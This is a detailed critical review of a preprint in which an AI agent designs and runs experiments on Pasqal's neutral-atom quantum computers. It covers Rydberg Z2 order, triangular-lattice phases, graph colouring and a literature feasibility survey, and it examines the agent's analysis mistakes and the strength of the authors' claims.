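The researchers suggested replacing the straight row with a ring, which has no ends. Atoms at the ends of a row have only one neighbour and behave differently. To limit this effect, Keesling and colleagues had discarded eight atoms at each end of their row, which left 35 atoms and 15 pairs at a distance of 20 places. A ring of 56 atoms has 56 pairs at that distance. An even number of atoms also lets the alternating pattern fit around the ring equally well in two ways, so both versions appear in the data, as $G(r)$ requires.

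The agent worked out a ring of 56 atoms for FC1. When the researchers pointed out that SA1 had a larger field of view, it worked out a ring of 96 atoms for that machine. The preprint does not give the atoms' positions. A circle of 56 atoms spaced 5 micrometres apart has a radius of 45 micrometres, but Pasqal lists a maximum radius of 35 micrometres for FC1's generation. The 96-atom circle would have a radius of 76 micrometres, against a listed maximum of 70. Either the machines' actual limits were wider than the listed ones or the rings were not circles.

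FC1 ran 2,000 shots and SA1 ran 1,000. The fitted correlation length was 4.2 places on both, against 3.9 for the Harvard data. Dalyac and colleagues say the three sets of measurements agree within statistical error at all 20 distances. The agreement is informative over the first several places, but not at longer distances. With $\xi=4.2$, the signal falls below a tenth of its initial size by the tenth place and below a hundredth by the twentieth, so any three data sets with similar short-range order would have similar values at those distances.

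The agent needed three messages from the researchers and less than an hour to get jobs running on the quantum computer. The measurements took longer. Machines of FC1's generation accept at most 500 shots per job, so 2,000 shots required at least four jobs. Pasqal's *Technical Overview for Advanced Users Orion Beta* (2025) gives a minimum rate of one successful run every four seconds. At that rate, the 2,000 shots would take 2.2 hours.

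### What the agent reproduced

The agent prepared Z2 order on two machines and measured how it decays with distance. It did not reproduce the main result of the 2018 paper, the relation between correlation length and sweep speed. A review by Bai and colleagues describes the Harvard experiment by that relation. The preprint gives one correlation length for each machine and no exponent $\mu$, so it does not test the Kibble-Zurek mechanism. Its result is closer to that of Bernien and colleagues, who prepared Z2 order in 51 atoms in 2017 and measured its decay.

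FC1 could probably have run the missing test. Harvard's fastest Z2 sweep was 4.3 times as fast as its slowest, and the agent had found that the slowest fit within FC1's time limit. If $\mu$ is one half, the correlation length should roughly double from the fastest sweep to the slowest. Testing five speeds with 2,000 shots each would take about 11 hours at the minimum rate. Noise might have spoiled the slower sweeps, but the result would still have been informative.

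The dependence on speed also makes the closeness of 3.9 and 4.2 less impressive than it looks. Because $\xi$ changes with the sweep, good machines can measure different values. Bernien and colleagues had measured 3.03 ± 0.06 with a different sweep. The interactions differed too. All of the Z2 sweeps in the 2018 paper had an $R_b/a$ of at least 1.58, so the interaction between neighbours was at least 16 times as strong as the drive, compared with 4.4 times on FC1. The preprint does not list the agent's final sweep or give uncertainties for its correlation lengths. The figure of 3.9 comes from a fit to points that Dalyac and colleagues took from one of the 2018 paper's graphs, and does not appear in that paper's text.

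In Quantonation's post, Jurczak calls the agreement "remarkable" and treats it as evidence that the hardware is maturing. The match between FC1 and SA1 supports this, since two machines of different generations gave the same correlation length on rings of different sizes. The match with Harvard shows that commercial machines can now produce Z2 order of similar quality to what a leading laboratory produced in 2018, but this has little to do with the agent.

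### How much of the answer was already in print

The agent was instructed to read the 2018 paper, which contains most of the procedure. The paper gives the formula for $G(r)$, describes the shape of the pulse, and tabulates the starting detuning, final detuning and range of speeds for each value of $R_b/a$.

Ready-made code was also available for the software that the agent used. Pulser's *Building 1D Rydberg Crystals* is a public tutorial based on the 2017 experiment. Its Z2 example has 11 atoms, a drive of 2 MHz, a sequence of 4.5 microseconds and an $R_b/a$ of 1.24, very close to the agent's 1.28. For Z3 and Z4, the tutorial reduces the spacing to 3.5 and 2.8 micrometres, which its idealised device allows. FC1's minimum is 5 micrometres, so anyone who compared the spacings could see the obstacle in the researchers' request without calculating anything. A published Pasqal tutorial for one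 of the company's emulators also covers the ring. It prepares the same alternating order on 10 atoms and explains why a ring with an even number of atoms has two equally good patterns.

Dalyac and colleagues do not say whether the agent consulted either tutorial, and the language models' training data may have included both tutorials and the Harvard papers. But the tutorials go no further than simulating about ten atoms, so the agent still had to find settings within FC1's limits, scale the register up to 56 and 96 atoms, and get usable data from two real machines.

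## Could it run an experiment that existed only as theory?

For the second test, Dalyac and colleagues chose a paper that contains calculations but no experiment. In *Order-by-disorder and emergent Kosterlitz-Thouless phase in triangular Rydberg array*, Guo, Hu and Li (2023) simulated atoms on a triangular lattice with quantum Monte Carlo, a method that calculates a quantum system's properties by random sampling. They predicted three ordered phases, in which one third, one half or two thirds of the atoms are in the Rydberg state. Physicists call this fraction the filling.

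Only the half-filled phase was still pure theory. *Programmable quantum simulation of 2D antiferromagnets with hundreds of Rydberg atoms* (Scholl, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) had already reported preparing the other two in a laboratory near Paris, the one-third phase on up to 147 atoms and the two-thirds phase on 108. The agent's source, the paper by Guo and colleagues, cites that experiment, so the agent could have learned of it there.

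The researchers deliberately kept the prompt open and did not tell the agent what to measure. They asked it to judge whether FC1 could realistically prepare and observe each phase, sort the phases into feasible, marginal and infeasible, and write a specification file for every phase it did not rule out.

### Frustration on a triangular lattice

In a checkerboard pattern on a square lattice, every atom is in the opposite state to all its nearest neighbours. This is impossible on a triangular lattice, because the three atoms at the corners of a triangle are all neighbours and, with only two states available, at least two must match. This conflict is called frustration.

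In the ordered phases, the lattice splits into three interleaved sublattices, A, B and C, with one atom from each in every small triangle. The atoms of one sublattice are excited at one-third filling, and those of two sublattices at two-thirds filling, which is the same pattern with excited and unexcited atoms swapped.

The detuning determines which pattern has the lower energy. Let $U$ be the interaction energy of two excited neighbours. A lattice of $N$ atoms has $3N$ neighbouring pairs, and $N$ of these join any two given sublattices. If only neighbours interact, the energies per atom are

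$$E_{1/3}=-\frac{\hbar\delta}{3},\qquad E_{2/3}=U-\frac{2\hbar\delta}{3}$$

They are equal at $\hbar\delta=3U$, and including more distant pairs raises this to about $3.19U$. Guo and colleagues set $R_b/a$ to 1.2, so $U=1.2^6\,\hbar\Omega\approx2.99\,\hbar\Omega$. The crossing is therefore at $\delta/\Omega\approx9.5$, where they found half filling.

Near this point, a triangle with one excited atom has about the same energy as a triangle with two, so a huge number of irregular arrangements have nearly the same energy. The drive can create a difference between them because it lowers the energy most for arrangements in which many atoms can change state with little added energy. According to Guo and colleagues, these arrangements favour a regular pattern. Physicists call this effect "order by disorder".

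It is still unknown whether the half-filled phase exists at zero temperature. In *Deconfined quantum criticality on a triangular Rydberg array* (2025), Bombieri, Zache and colleagues simulated narrow cylinders of atoms and found a continuous transition from one-third to two-thirds filling, with no phase in between. They could not settle the question for a full two-dimensional lattice, but suggested that larger experiments might.

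### The feasibility table

The agent based its verdicts on FC1's maximum detuning of 10 MHz. For a phase at a given $\delta/\Omega$, the drive can be at most 10 MHz divided by that ratio or the machine's cap of 2 MHz, whichever is lower. The team later used a 4-microsecond ramp at full drive, and the fourth column below shows how long that ramp would have to last at the weaker drives.

| Phase | $\delta/\Omega$ | Highest $\Omega/2\pi$ | Equivalent ramp | Agent's verdict |
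|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 filling | 1.22 | 2 MHz | 4 µs | Feasible |
| 1/2 filling | 9.5 | 1.05 MHz | 7.6 µs | Marginal |
| 2/3 filling | 17.8 | 0.56 MHz | 14 µs | Infeasible |

The ramp gets longer because $\delta/\Omega$ and $R_b/a$ are fixed, which makes every term in the energy function proportional to $\Omega$. Halving $\Omega$ halves the whole function, so the atoms go through the same evolution at half the speed.

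Keeping the ramp at 4 microseconds would leave more atoms in the wrong state. During a sweep, the lowest-energy state and the next one approach each other to within some smallest gap $g$. For two levels, the probability of jumping to the upper one is

$$p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi g^2}{2\hbar v}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate at which the sweep changes the energy difference between the two competing configurations. If all energies halve and the duration stays the same, $g^2$ falls to a quarter and $v$ to a half, so the exponent halves. A 1 per cent chance of a jump becomes 10 per cent.

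A slower ramp runs into the machine's 6-microsecond limit and gives noise more time to destroy the quantum state. Scholl and colleagues faced the same trade-off and settled on sweeps of 6 to 7.5 microseconds. They also note that on a triangular lattice the gap shrinks exponentially as atoms are added, so even the feasible phase gets harder to prepare on a larger register.

These conclusions depend on the machine's current settings. In March 2025, Pasqal listed a maximum detuning of 7.75 MHz for FC1's generation, which would have lowered the drive for half filling to 0.82 MHz.

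The table's last row contains a mistake. Guo and colleagues calculated that order first appears at 1.22 as the detuning rises, but 17.8 is where the two-thirds phase ends. The phase diagram is symmetric about 9.5, and each of these edges is 8.3 away from that centre. The two-thirds phase therefore starts not far above 9.5, and a point well inside it, at 14, would need a drive of 0.71 MHz and a ramp of about 11 microseconds. That ramp is still too long, so the conclusion holds at this blockade ratio.

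A more serious limitation is that the agent kept the ratio at 1.2. The phases cross at a fixed multiple of $U$, and $U$ falls steeply as the atoms move apart. Scholl and colleagues spaced their atoms so that $U$ corresponded to 1.95 MHz. In their simulation of the two-thirds phase, the detuning was $4U$, or 7.8 MHz, which is within FC1's limit. Atoms on FC1 would have the same $U$ at a spacing of about 6.4 micrometres.

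At that spacing and full drive, $R_b$ equals $a$, and *Exploring ground state phase diagrams of Rydberg atom arrays* (2026) gives a disordered state there even at higher detuning. But Scholl and colleagues reduced the drive to zero by the end of the sweep, which takes the atoms out of that region. A similar sweep would barely have fit on FC1, but it was worth simulating. Dalyac and colleagues acknowledge that a different blockade ratio could make both deeper phases reachable, but they do not report that the agent suggested it.

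### The missing order parameter

The researchers then told the agent to write and test sequences for the phases it considered viable. Of the four observables in the source, it kept the mean magnetisation and the structure factor, which measures how strongly the excitations repeat with a given spacing. It dropped the order parameter that identifies the pattern.

The mean magnetisation counts each excited atom as +1 and each ground-state atom as −1, and averages over the register. It depends only on how many atoms are excited. A patch of nine atoms shows why that is not enough:

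```
A   B   C
  C   A   B
    B   C   A
```

Suppose that opposite edges of the patch join up, so that every atom has six neighbours. The order parameter is the staggered magnetisation,

$$m=\frac{3}{N}\left(n_A+\omega\,n_B+\omega^2\,n_C\right),\qquad \omega=e^{2\pi i/3}$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of excited atoms on each sublattice. The factors 1, $\omega$ and $\omega^2$ are three arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. For nine atoms, the fraction in front is 1/3.

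| Excited atoms on A, B, C | Mean magnetisation | $m$ | $\lvert m\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | −1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 0 | −1/3 | $\omega$ | 1 |
| 0, 0, 3 | −1/3 | $\omega^2$ | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have perfect one-third order and the last has none, but the mean magnetisation is the same in every row.

The table also shows why the size of $m$ has to be computed for each shot before averaging. If the excitations settle on A in a third of the shots, on B in another third and on C in the rest, every shot is perfectly ordered and the average of $|m|$ is 1. But the average of $m$ is $(1+\omega+\omega^2)/3=0$, the same as for no order at all. An agent that copied the source's formula literally could also have made the mistake of averaging first, because Guo and colleagues write the formula with the average occupation of each atom.

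A nonzero $|m|$ does not establish order on a small register. Three excitations placed at random among nine atoms give an average $|m|$ of 0.41, because they rarely spread evenly over the sublattices. At the same one-third filling, the average for random placement falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, to about 0.18 for 49 atoms and 0.13 for 100. In an ordered phase $|m|$ levels off instead, so experimenters compare several register sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Guo and colleagues did this with the Binder ratio, $\langle|m|^4\rangle/\langle|m|^2\rangle^2$, which approaches 1 in an ordered phase and 2 in a disordered one as the lattice grows. The agent had also left out this step.

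Its choice of observables was less bad than the mean magnetisation alone would suggest. For the spacing of the three-sublattice pattern, the structure factor is

$$S=\frac{N}{9}\,\big\langle |m|^2\big\rangle$$

For 49 atoms, it is about 5.4 in a perfect one-third pattern and about 0.2 for random placement. Dalyac and colleagues call it an appropriate diagnostic. If the agent evaluated it for that spacing, its results already contained the mean square of the missing quantity. The filling is also useful, because $|m|$ is 1 for both perfect one-third and perfect two-thirds order and so can't distinguish them. Bombieri and colleagues tell those phases apart by the direction of $m$.

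All of these observables come from the same bitstrings, so correcting the choice only required reanalyzing the existing measurements. Finite-size scaling did require new runs.

### What FC1 measured

The agent identified $m$ and designed two rhombus-shaped registers, with guidance from the researchers on both tasks. One register had 7 atoms on each side (49 in total) and the other had 10 (100 in total). The atoms were 5.3 micrometres apart, which gave an $R_b/a$ of 1.21. The drive was at its maximum of 2 MHz, and the detuning rose linearly from −4 MHz over 4 microseconds. FC1 ran 300 shots for each point on the curve.

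The side lengths matter because real registers have edges, while Guo and colleagues simulated lattices without any. A side of 7 or 10 atoms is a whole number of three-atom repeats plus one, so all four corners belong to the same sublattice. With a side of 9, the corners would belong to different sublattices, and each could start a different version of the pattern. *Exploring ground state phase diagrams of Rydberg atom arrays* uses the same rule. *Stabilization of bulk quantum orders in finite Rydberg atom arrays* (2026) describes a simulated 13-by-13 square array in which excitations are pinned at the boundary in an arrangement that conflicts with the order inside. In the agent's registers, 24 of the 49 atoms in the smaller one and 36 of the 100 in the larger one are on the edge.

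The preprint is inconsistent about what these edges do. According to the caption of its graph, the boundary pins a single sublattice, but according to the main text, the sublattice varies from shot to shot. On the smaller register, the favoured sublattice has 17 atoms and the other two have 16 each, so an ideal slow sweep should select it every time. Fast or noisy sweeps could still end in either of the other two. Averaging $|m|$ works in either case, and plotting the direction of $m$ for each shot would show which description is right.

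The outermost atoms of the larger, 100-atom rhombus are about 41 micrometres from its centre, so FC1's real limit must have been wider than its listed radius of 35 micrometres. This helps with a puzzle from the first experiment, where a circular ring of 56 atoms would not have fitted within the listed radius.

The data showed the one-third plateau, a range of detunings over which the order stays strong. Its height was roughly half of what Guo and colleagues had calculated. If they had calculated 0.8, for example, the measured value would be about 0.4, well above the level for random placement at either size. The measurements support the presence of one-third order, but two sizes give only limited evidence of how it scales. The preprint also does not report a Binder ratio, which the team could have computed from the same shots.

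Dalyac and colleagues give three causes for the missing half:

- Finite size. The calculation describes an infinitely large lattice, and a small register with edges blurs the transition.
- The speed of the ramp. Some of the atoms end up in higher-energy arrangements because the sweep is too fast.
- Hardware noise. At FC1's typical error rates, misread atoms account for only about 8 per cent of the signal, so most of any loss from noise must come from elsewhere, such as small errors in the atoms' positions.

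They do not say how much each cause contributes. The 49-atom measurements fell within the range of the noisy simulation, so the three causes together can explain the result at that size. A noiseless simulation of the same ramp, which the workflow produces anyway, would separate the effect of the noise from that of the other two causes. Scholl and colleagues also measured less one-third order than they had simulated, even when the simulation included the imperfections they knew about. They suspected that the abrupt transition into this phase is unusually sensitive to small errors.

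The agent therefore got a real signal of a phase that physicists had first prepared in 2020. It did not reach the half-filled phase, the only one of the three that nobody had yet observed.

### Why the mistake was hard to notice

The agent took 43 exchanges to reach a physically sound experiment, compared with three messages from the researchers in the first test. The preprint does not break down the 43, so they may include routine questions and design changes as well as corrections. The second prompt was also much more open-ended, so the two counts are a poor measure of relative difficulty.

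The run itself showed no sign of the problem. The code worked, and a physicist would expect the mean magnetisation to rise smoothly with the detuning as more atoms become excited. The emulator could not detect the error either, because it calculates whatever observable the specification contains. Dalyac and colleagues conclude that only domain expertise could reveal the error. They describe a tendency to choose the quantity that is easiest to compute over the one that certifies the phase.

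That conclusion is too strong. Guo and colleagues define the missing quantity, the order parameter, in their second equation, so it was not unwritten laboratory knowledge. The workflow could have required the agent to list every observable in the source and justify each one it left out. A reader who knew little about frustrated magnets might then have asked why the order parameter was left out.

As another automatic check, the software could randomly shuffle each measured bitstring's zeros and ones among the atoms and recompute the observables. Shuffling leaves the mean magnetisation unchanged, so that quantity cannot be evidence of a spatial pattern. For a well-ordered register, shuffling would reduce $|m|$ to about 0.18 at 49 atoms and 0.13 at 100. The test needs no extra time on the quantum computer, and the agent could try it on simulated shots before submitting anything. It would not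 have helped the agent choose the register sizes, which required recognising that the lattices in its source had no edges and that FC1's registers did.

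## Could it build an optimisation program from a patent?

For the third test, Dalyac and colleagues gave the agent a patent application, PCT/EP2024/081690, which Pasqal filed in 2024. It describes a way to use Rydberg atoms to estimate the chromatic number of a graph, but does not explain how to do this on current machines. The researchers asked the agent to implement the method on FC1, compare the results with those of an ordinary algorithm on random graphs, and document every point where it had to depart from the patent because of the hardware.

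### Colouring a graph with atoms

Graph colouring gives each point, or vertex, a colour so that linked vertices have different colours. The chromatic number $\chi$ is the smallest number of colours needed. Pasqal's *Noise Resilient Quantum Computing method for Cellular Networks* treats the assignment of identifiers to cells in a mobile network as a colouring problem.

An independent set is a set of vertices with no links between them. All the vertices of one colour form such a set, so colouring a graph with four colours is the same task as dividing it into four independent sets.

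The test used unit-disk graphs, in which two points on a plane are linked if they are closer than a fixed distance. These graphs suit neutral atoms well because, with an atom at each point and a blockade radius equal to the linking distance, linked atoms can't both be excited. *Graph Algorithms with Neutral Atom Quantum Processors* (2024) explains that the blockade therefore confines the register to superpositions of independent sets. Measuring the register gives one of these sets, made up of the excited atoms.

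Real atoms follow this rule only approximately, because their interaction weakens gradually with distance. In the graph, a pair just inside the blockade radius is linked and a pair just outside it is not, although the atoms behave much the same in both cases. A random graph usually has some pairs near this radius, so a few shots will contain linked atoms that are both excited.

### One colour per round

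The patent's method, called project-and-expel, starts with all atoms in the ground state. A laser pulse at the resonant frequency puts them into a superposition of independent sets, and a measurement selects one set. The atoms in that set receive the first colour and leave the register. The process repeats on the remaining atoms, with a new colour each round, until every atom has a colour. The number of rounds is the estimate of $\chi$. It can be too high but never too low, because the rounds always produce a valid colouring.

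Four vertices in a row show how the estimate can be too high:

```
a --- b --- c --- d
```

If the first round selects {a, c}, then b and d remain. They are not linked, so the second round can take both, and two colours are enough. If the first round selects {a, d}, then b and c remain. They are linked, so each needs its own round, which makes three colours in total.

Always choosing the largest set would not solve this problem, because {a, c} and {a, d} both have two members and no independent set in this graph has three. The physics also favours the worse choice, {a, d}, which has slightly less interaction energy because a and d are further apart than a and c in an evenly spaced row.

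The agent dealt with this with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends each one. It took 200 shots per round for each of three candidate colourings, and kept the best finished one. On the four-vertex path, the three candidates might begin with {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. The first and last finish in two rounds, so the poor start from {a, d} does no harm. A larger graph has far more than three reasonable starts, and a bad choice may only become clear several rounds later.

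### Separate jobs instead of expelled atoms

FC1 cannot remove the selected atoms and continue with the rest in the same run, so the agent moved this step into software. After each round, an ordinary program read the measurements, removed the coloured vertices and submitted a new job with atoms only at the remaining vertices.

Two features of Pasqal's cloud made this practical. With a mappable register, the programmer fixes a layout of laser traps once and decides later which ones to fill. An open batch accepts new jobs while it is running. Pasqal's *Batches of jobs* says the machine stays reserved for the batch until it finishes, so the rounds do not have to queue separately. The documentation recommends open batches for algorithms whose next settings depend on earlier results, and has sample code for both features. The researchers had not told the agent to use either feature, and it worked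 out the combination in a dialogue with them. It also found in the documentation that the cloud rejects jobs in which too few traps are filled, which matters in late rounds, when only a handful of atoms remain.

Running separate jobs also let the agent choose a set from 200 shots, whereas the physical removal in the patent's procedure limits the experiment to the set from a single shot.

A classical repair step handled shots in which two linked atoms were both excited. The preprint does not give the rule, but the simplest one would drop one atom from each such pair and leave it for a later round. Some such step is necessary even if the blockade works perfectly, because the measurement can wrongly record an atom as excited. If 20 of 80 atoms are excited, the chance of this happening to at least one of the other 60 is about 45 per cent at FC1's typical error rates.

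### How close the colourings came

The agent ran the quantum procedure on 75 random graphs of 15 to 80 atoms. The classical algorithm DSATUR coloured them with four or five colours at every size. The gap is how many more colours the quantum procedure used than DSATUR.

| Graphs | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| 20 atoms (10 graphs) | 0.00 |
| 80 atoms | 1.44 |
| All 75 graphs | 0.84 |

No graph had a gap above 2. At 80 atoms, that limit, the mean and the standard deviation of 0.50 together imply that the procedure used at least one extra colour on practically every graph. The figures are consistent with nine graphs, five with a gap of 1 and four with a gap of 2. The procedure was reliable on small graphs but used about a third more colours than necessary on the largest.

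Researchers from Pasqal and the Italian LINKS Foundation had already done comparable work on small graphs. They ran a colouring algorithm on an earlier Pasqal machine and found the best answer for all four graphs, which used 7, 7, 10 and 19 qubits according to slides from the French organisation Teratec. The agent's 20-atom result is about as good, and its larger graphs are well beyond that range.

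Part of the gap comes from unlucky choices of independent set, and hardware errors probably add to it. Any excited atoms that the measurement misses stay uncoloured and may need an extra round.

The weak drive is another likely cause. The test used a blockade radius of 10 micrometres, which on FC1 requires a drive of about 0.14 MHz, barely more than the machine's typical detuning error of 0.1 MHz. With an error of that size, a resonant pulse has at most about a 65 per cent chance of exciting a lone atom, so many shots would return smaller sets than they could have. Dalyac and colleagues do not separate these causes, and the preprint does not describe the agent's pulse in enough detail for a reader to do so.

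The preprint doesn't report running the same beam search on independent sets that an ordinary computer had picked at random. This would have been a useful control, because if random sets had given the same gaps, the quantum processor would have contributed nothing to the quality of the colourings.

### What DSATUR can and cannot establish

DSATUR colours one vertex at a time. At each step it picks the vertex whose neighbours already have the largest number of different colours, and gives it the first colour that none of them has. This is a heuristic, a fast rule that usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one. *New Integer Linear Programming Models for the Vertex Coloring Problem* (2017) notes that researchers also use the name for an exact method, which starts from the heuristic's colouring and searches systematically for a better one.

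Dalyac and colleagues call their DSATUR figures the "classical optimum", which would be right for the exact version of the method, but they do not say which version they ran. The agent could easily have used the heuristic version, because that is what the "DSATUR" option runs in *greedy_color*, a function in the widely used Python library NetworkX.

The heuristic sometimes misses the optimum on graphs of this general type. In *One Color Preprocessing Improves DSATUR* (2026), it used 13 colours on DSJR500.1, a standard test graph of 500 points linked by distance. The best possible number is 12, according to *SAT Encoding of Partial Ordering Models for Graph Coloring Problems* (2024). The true gap on any of the agent's graphs can't be smaller than the reported one, and it is larger if the heuristic missed the optimum there.

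Such errors are less likely on graphs of at most 80 vertices that need only four or five colours, and checking for them would take very little computing time. In *A Customized SAT-based Solver for Graph Coloring* (2025), several exact programs solved DSJR500.1 in about a tenth of a second. An even simpler check is often enough. If DSATUR uses four colours and the graph contains four vertices that are all linked to one another, four is the optimum.

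The DSATUR heuristic coloured a sparse graph of 125 vertices in five milliseconds. On the quantum processor, five rounds of three candidates, with 200 shots per candidate, come to 3,000 shots, which would take more than three hours at FC1's minimum rate of one run every four seconds. The test therefore gives no evidence of a quantum advantage, and Dalyac and colleagues do not claim one. In slides from the year before, *Benchmarking optimisation problems with neutral atoms* (2025), Dalyac wrote that classical methods can exploit the local structure of such problems, and called a thousand atoms and a thousand runs per second a necessary step towards an advantage.

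The agent's achievement was coordinating the steps. It turned a general description into a program that ran over several rounds on a real quantum computer, used each measurement to decide what to run next, and kept track of three candidate solutions.

### The error that looked like a hardware fault

An unexpectedly large share of the shots appeared to break the rule, with linked atoms excited together. The agent confidently blamed the quantum processor, concluding that the blockade was leaking and atoms were reaching the Rydberg state when an excited neighbour should have prevented it. In Quantonation's post, Jurczak calls the explanation convincing. It was plausible, because some leakage does occur near the edge of the blockade radius.

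The blockade was not the problem. The list of atomic coordinates was in one order and the bits in each measured string were in another, so the program assigned the measurements to the wrong vertices. The path a-b-c-d shows the effect. Suppose that the bits arrive in the order a, b, c, d, but the program assumes a, c, b, d:

| Atoms actually excited | Bitstring | Atoms according to the program | Apparent result |
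|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 1010 | a, b | Breaks the rule |
| b, d | 0101 | c, d | Breaks the rule |
| a, d | 1001 | a, d | Valid |

All three shots are valid, but two appear to violate the blockade. Only {a, d}, the choice that leads to three colours, still looks right. The mix-up can also hide a real violation. For example, if a and b were both excited, the program would report a and c.

This kind of swap is easy to make with Pasqal's software. An example in Pasqal's *Register Layouts & Mappable Registers* assigns qubits q0, q2, q1 and q3 to traps 0, 15, 20 and 50, respectively. Pulser returns the qubits in numerical order, which puts the traps in the order 0, 20, 15, 50. A program that kept the original list would swap the second and third atoms, as in the table. Dalyac and colleagues do not say whether the agent's error arose this way. A program can avoid the swap by using `atom_order`,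 a field in Pulser's results that Pasqal's *SampledResult* defines as the order of the atoms in the bitstrings.

Experts found the bug by checking how the program matched the raw shots to the graph. The preprint gives no further details of the search. Since June 2026, Pasqal's web portal has offered a visual version of this check. Pasqal's *See Your Results Light Up the Register!* explains that pointing at a bitstring lights up the excited atoms on a picture of the register. If the portal shows well-separated atoms where the agent's script reports linked ones, the script is wrong.

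The agent could also have tested its own diagnosis, without new measurements, by counting the violations at each distance between atoms. Leakage should be most common between atoms almost 10 micrometres apart, where the interaction barely exceeds the drive. At 5 micrometres the interaction is 64 times as strong as the drive, so two atoms that close should very rarely both be excited. Scrambled labels, by contrast, produce apparent violations at both short and long distances.

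Unlike the unsuitable observable in the second experiment, this mistake produced a visible symptom, and the agent noticed it. But its explanation fit the symptom well enough that the agent had no obvious reason to keep looking. The repair step could have made the mistake harder to spot. If it dropped atoms until no linked pair remained, the program would still have produced valid colourings from scrambled data, only with more colours than necessary. Anyone who looked only at the final colourings would have seen a somewhat larger gap and might well have accepted the leakage explanation.

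Each round's measurements determined which atoms the next round contained, so with the wrong labels, the program removed the wrong atoms. Even with corrected labels, only the first round's data could be reused, and the later rounds had to run again. In the second experiment, the researchers could compute the right quantity from the existing bitstrings.

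## How many published proposals could today's machines run?

Dalyac and colleagues chose the sources for their three experiments themselves, so the results can't show how much of the literature a Pasqal machine could run. To estimate that, they had a second, simpler agent read several hundred theory papers on arrays of Rydberg atoms and judge, without running any experiments, whether each proposal fits the hardware. The agent judged that 49 per cent of the papers it could classify would fit Pasqal's public machines, either as written or with modest changes.

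### From nine searches to 526 papers

On 23 May 2026, the researchers ran nine queries on the abstract index of arXiv, the server where physicists post most of their preprints. The queries returned 1,966 hits from 1,108 different papers. A filter then removed papers that had matched by accident, which left 633. For example, Pasqal calls several of its machines FRESNEL, but Fresnel is also a common word in optics. The agent classified 526 of the remaining papers. It could not classify the other 107 because the PDF was unreadable or gave too little detail.

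These counts are inconsistent, because the query for "Pulser", "Pasqal" or "FRESNEL" alone had 1,188 hits. A single query should list each paper only once, so the nine together should have found at least 1,188 different papers, not 1,108. A cap on the number of results downloaded would explain the difference, but the preprint does not mention one. Most of the missing papers were probably about optics, and if so, leaving them out has little effect on the final 633.

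The agent read the full text of each paper and applied five rules:

- The proposal needs at most 100 atoms, which is FC1's capacity.
- It uses a global drive, meaning that the laser acts on all atoms alike.
- The atoms interact through the Ising or blockade interaction, as in the energy function of Pasqal's machines.
- Nobody measures any atoms until the program has finished.
- The readout is plain: it records each atom as 0 or 1, with no extra pulse beforehand to reveal some other property of the qubits.

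A paper that met all five rules counted as implementable. Any other paper was classified by the first rule it broke, unless it was too vague to judge.

| Class | Papers | Share of 526 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementable as written | 225 | 42.8% |
| Implementable with modest changes | 33 | 6.3% |
| Needs XY interactions | 141 | 26.8% |
| Needs control of single atoms | 87 | 16.5% |
| Needs more than 100 atoms | 17 | 3.2% |
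| Needs measurements midway | 9 | 1.7% |
| Needs a different readout | 5 | 1.0% |
| Too vague to judge | 9 | 1.7% |

The "modest changes" fill in something the paper leaves unspecified, such as the observable, the pulse schedule or a range of parameters.

The 258 implementable papers are 49 per cent of those classified and 41 per cent of the 633 on topic. The share of the 633 would rise to 58 per cent if all 107 unclassified papers were also implementable, but that is unlikely because some were unclassified for giving so little detail.

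### What "implementable" leaves out

The agent stored a justification for each rule, with a reference to the relevant section or figure, so that a person could check its classifications. Dalyac and colleagues do not report that anyone did, and they give no error rate. The preprint includes neither the justifications nor a list of the papers.

Physicists could audit the agent's judgments quickly. If they checked 100 papers at random and agreed with the agent on 90, they would know its accuracy to within about six percentage points. They would also need to check which way the errors went. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out in the total, but if a fifth of the 258 papers judged implementable were not, and the agent had wrongly rejected none, the implementable share would fall from 49 to 39 per cent.

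A bigger problem is that the five rules don't cover atom spacing, drive strength, detuning range or sequence length, which were the limits that mattered in the first two experiments. The Z3 experiment of Keesling and colleagues used 51 atoms, a global laser, the blockade and a single plain readout at the end. It would pass all five rules, yet the first agent correctly found that it far exceeded FC1's limits. The triangular-lattice proposal of Guo and colleagues would also pass once scaled down to 100 atoms, but FC1 prepared only one of its three phases.

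A proposal that passes the rules may also fail to produce a signal above the noise. Dalyac and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that each protocol would still have to be adapted to the device, a step that took 43 exchanges for the triangular lattice. In the body of the preprint, they fairly call the 258 papers "viable starting points". The preprint's summary makes a stronger claim, that about half of the papers could "immediately be explored experimentally". Jurczak also went further when he told investors on 2 July that 49 per cent were "runnable on today's hardware".

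The choice of queries also affects the percentage. Papers that mention Pasqal or Pulser in their abstracts are more likely than most to suit Pasqal's machines, so including those names in the search probably raises the share. Another query covered Rydberg papers on XY models and related interactions, which the third rule excludes, and its 204 hits lower the share. The preprint does not break down the results by query, so the net effect is unknown. No query targeted quantum gates or error correction, two large subjects in neutral-atom computing that the analog machines do not support. The 49 per cent therefore applies mainly to proposals for analog experiments.

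### XY interactions and local addressing

Two missing capabilities account for 228 of the 268 papers that did not qualify, or 85 per cent.

The larger class needs XY interactions, which make two atoms exchange states, so that 01 becomes 10 and back again. Pasqal's *QPU Hamiltonian* gives the interaction as

$$H_{XY}=\sum_{i>j}\frac{C_3\,(1-3\cos^2\theta_{ij})}{r_{ij}^{3}}\left(\sigma^+_i\sigma^-_j+\sigma^-_i\sigma^+_j\right)$$

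Here $\sigma^+$ turns a 0 into a 1, $\sigma^-$ does the reverse, $C_3$ is a constant, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the magnetic field and the line joining the two atoms. If the interaction strength corresponds to 1 MHz, a pair that starts in 01 reaches 10 after a quarter of a microsecond. With the drive off, the same pair under the Ising interaction would stay in 01.

An excitation can therefore hop from atom to atom like a particle moving through a material, which makes XY interactions useful for studying transport. They also describe magnets whose spins can point in any direction within a plane. The XY interaction reaches further than the Ising one, because doubling the distance weakens it by a factor of 8 instead of 64. Experimenters produce it by storing both 0 and 1 in Rydberg states and driving the atoms with microwaves. Pasqal's emulator can simulate this mode, but according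 to Pasqal, its quantum processors currently offer only the Ising-type interaction.

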